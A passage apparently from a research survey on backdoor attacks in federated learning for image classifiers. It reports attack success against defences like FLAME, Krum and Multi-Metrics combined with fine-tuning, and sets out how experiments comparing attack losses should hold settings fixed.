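Against FLAME, the attacker adds two terms to its loss. One rewards pointing in the same direction as accepted honest models, and the other penalises an update for being too short. The distance penalties in constrain-and-scale and SABLE instead discourage long updates. The difference makes sense because FLAME groups models by angle and then clips and adds noise, so an update that is too short may not survive.

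The main tests used a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. One, two, four or eight of them were malicious. An attack counted as successful if ASR exceeded 50%. One attacker broke norm clipping (90.5% ASR) and Krum (97.3%), and two narrowly broke FLAME (55.6%). It took four to break Multi-Metrics, which scores models by three measures of distance and keeps the best-scoring 30%.

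The combined defence runs one of these rules during training and then fine-tunes the final model, with clipped gradients, on clean images equal to 4% of the training set. Fine-tuning alone failed against one attacker. The table gives ASR and accuracy for the smallest number of attackers that broke the combined defence, or for eight attackers if no number did.

| Rule during training | Attackers needed without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
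| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The first three combinations also held against eight attackers on non-IID CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. This is strong evidence that the two types of defence complement each other, since each part fails alone. But "unbroken" means an ASR below 50%, and with Multi-Metrics the model still gave more than a third of triggered images the attacker's label. Main-task accuracy was 5 to 10 points below the 84.6% of an undefended model with eight attackers.

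The attacks on the combined defences may also not be the strongest possible. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an optimal attack on the first rule is also optimal against the combination, because a larger deviation helps against both. This follows only if the size of the deviation is all that matters. An attacker who trains specifically to survive fine-tuning might choose a deviation of the same size in a different direction.

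Against the same three combinations, ordinary patch relabelling with eight attackers reached an ASR of 3.1% to 4.0%, while the adaptive attacks reached 13.7% to 35.5%. This gap doesn't show how much their losses contributed, because the adaptive attackers also knew the honest updates and moved or stretched their own updates. Measuring that contribution would have required a comparison with an attacker who had the same knowledge and made the same adjustments but trained on cross-entropy alone.

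### What a loss comparison must hold fixed

The three-arm design of Lian and colleagues can also be used to test losses. The first arm is plain relabelling, the second is the new attack with only its special loss replaced by cross-entropy, and the third is the complete new attack. Only the difference between the second and third arms can be attributed to the loss. For SABLE, the second arm would keep the edited photo pairs, the masking and the weight on triggered images.

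A comparison of two losses needs the same malicious clients and the same sequence of selected clients in both runs. With a 10% chance of selection in each of 200 rounds, one attacker takes part 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If each run samples clients independently, one loss could easily be tested with 16 malicious updates and the other with 24.

The clients should poison the same examples in the same way in both arms of the comparison. If the attack optimises its trigger, at least one test should use the same finished trigger in both arms, and the experiment should measure how well that trigger works on an unpoisoned model.

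**Update length.** An outlier-suppressing loss usually produces a shorter update at the same learning rate, so a lower ASR could simply reflect less training. Scaling both updates to the same length removes this difference but introduces another, because a scaled update differs from one produced by longer training. Lian and colleagues faced a similar problem, since a split trigger can't match a full one in both poisoned images and altered pixels. They ran one comparison matching each. A loss study should also run two comparisons, one with equal training settings and one with equal update length.

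The separate search for each loss's learning rate should also cover the number of local passes, and it should run on a seed that the final results don't use. Reusing settings chosen for cross-entropy would repeat the error that made splitting look 50 points worse on small networks.

Comparisons of losses should use the same server rule, server learning rate and stage of training. If the server filters updates, the paper should report how many malicious ones it accepted, which would show whether the loss strengthened the backdoor or helped it past the filter. It should also report ASR at fixed times after the last malicious update. Results should be given for each seed because backdoors often either take hold or fail completely. In the convolutional test on digits, the effect of splitting the trigger ranged from −95.1 to +2.2 points across five seeds, so the average of −56.1 is a poor summary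 of them.

### A curve over the backdoor weight

Even with all of this fixed, a comparison at one backdoor weight $\lambda$ can mislead, because a new loss may change the balance between the clean and poisoned examples. Suppose the loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $w_c$ on clean examples and by $w_b$ on poisoned ones. Apart from the overall size of the step, it then acts like cross-entropy with a backdoor weight of

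$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda\, w_b}{(1-\lambda)\, w_c + \lambda\, w_b}$$

Suppose the loss is generalised cross-entropy with $q=0.7$, and 20 of the 64 examples in a batch are poisoned, so that $\lambda \approx 0.31$. If the model gives clean labels a probability of 0.9 and the target label 0.01, then $w_c \approx 0.93$, $w_b \approx 0.04$ and $\lambda' \approx 0.02$. Once the target label's probability reaches 0.6, $\lambda'$ rises to about 0.25. No single cross-entropy weight matches this loss throughout training, so the experiment has to run each loss at several weights.

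The invented figures below show how one weight can give the wrong answer. Each cell contains main-task accuracy, then ASR.

| Backdoor weight | Cross-entropy | New loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 92% / 60% | 91% / 78% |
| 0.2 | 91% / 80% | 89% / 88% |
| 0.3 | 89% / 90% | 86% / 93% |

A paper that tested only $\lambda=0.1$ would report that the new loss raises ASR by 18 points and lowers accuracy by one point. But an attacker willing to lose that point could keep cross-entropy, double the weight and reach 80% ASR. At 89% accuracy, cross-entropy is again two points ahead. The new loss has moved the attack along the trade-off between ASR and accuracy without improving that trade-off. It would be an improvement only if its curve of ASR against main-task accuracy lay above the cross-entropy curve, at least over the range of accuracy that an attacker could accept. If the curves cross, the better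 loss depends on how much accuracy the attacker can accept losing.

The curve should start at $\lambda=0$, where any ASR comes from the trigger itself. It should also avoid conditions where every attack succeeds. IBA scored close to 100% under most of *BackFed*'s server rules, so a better loss could hardly raise its ASR there. If main-task accuracy barely changes with $\lambda$, as happened on CIFAR-10 in *Act in Collusion*, the curve is almost vertical and accuracy doesn't distinguish the losses. In that case, plotting ASR directly against $\lambda$, with fewer attackers or after a period of honest training, would be more informative.

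This is feasible. Testing two losses at five weights and three learning rates takes 30 tuning runs on one seed. Running the best learning rate for each loss and weight on five more seeds takes another 50. The total is 80 runs for each dataset and server rule, less than a tenth of the number in the trigger-splitting study.
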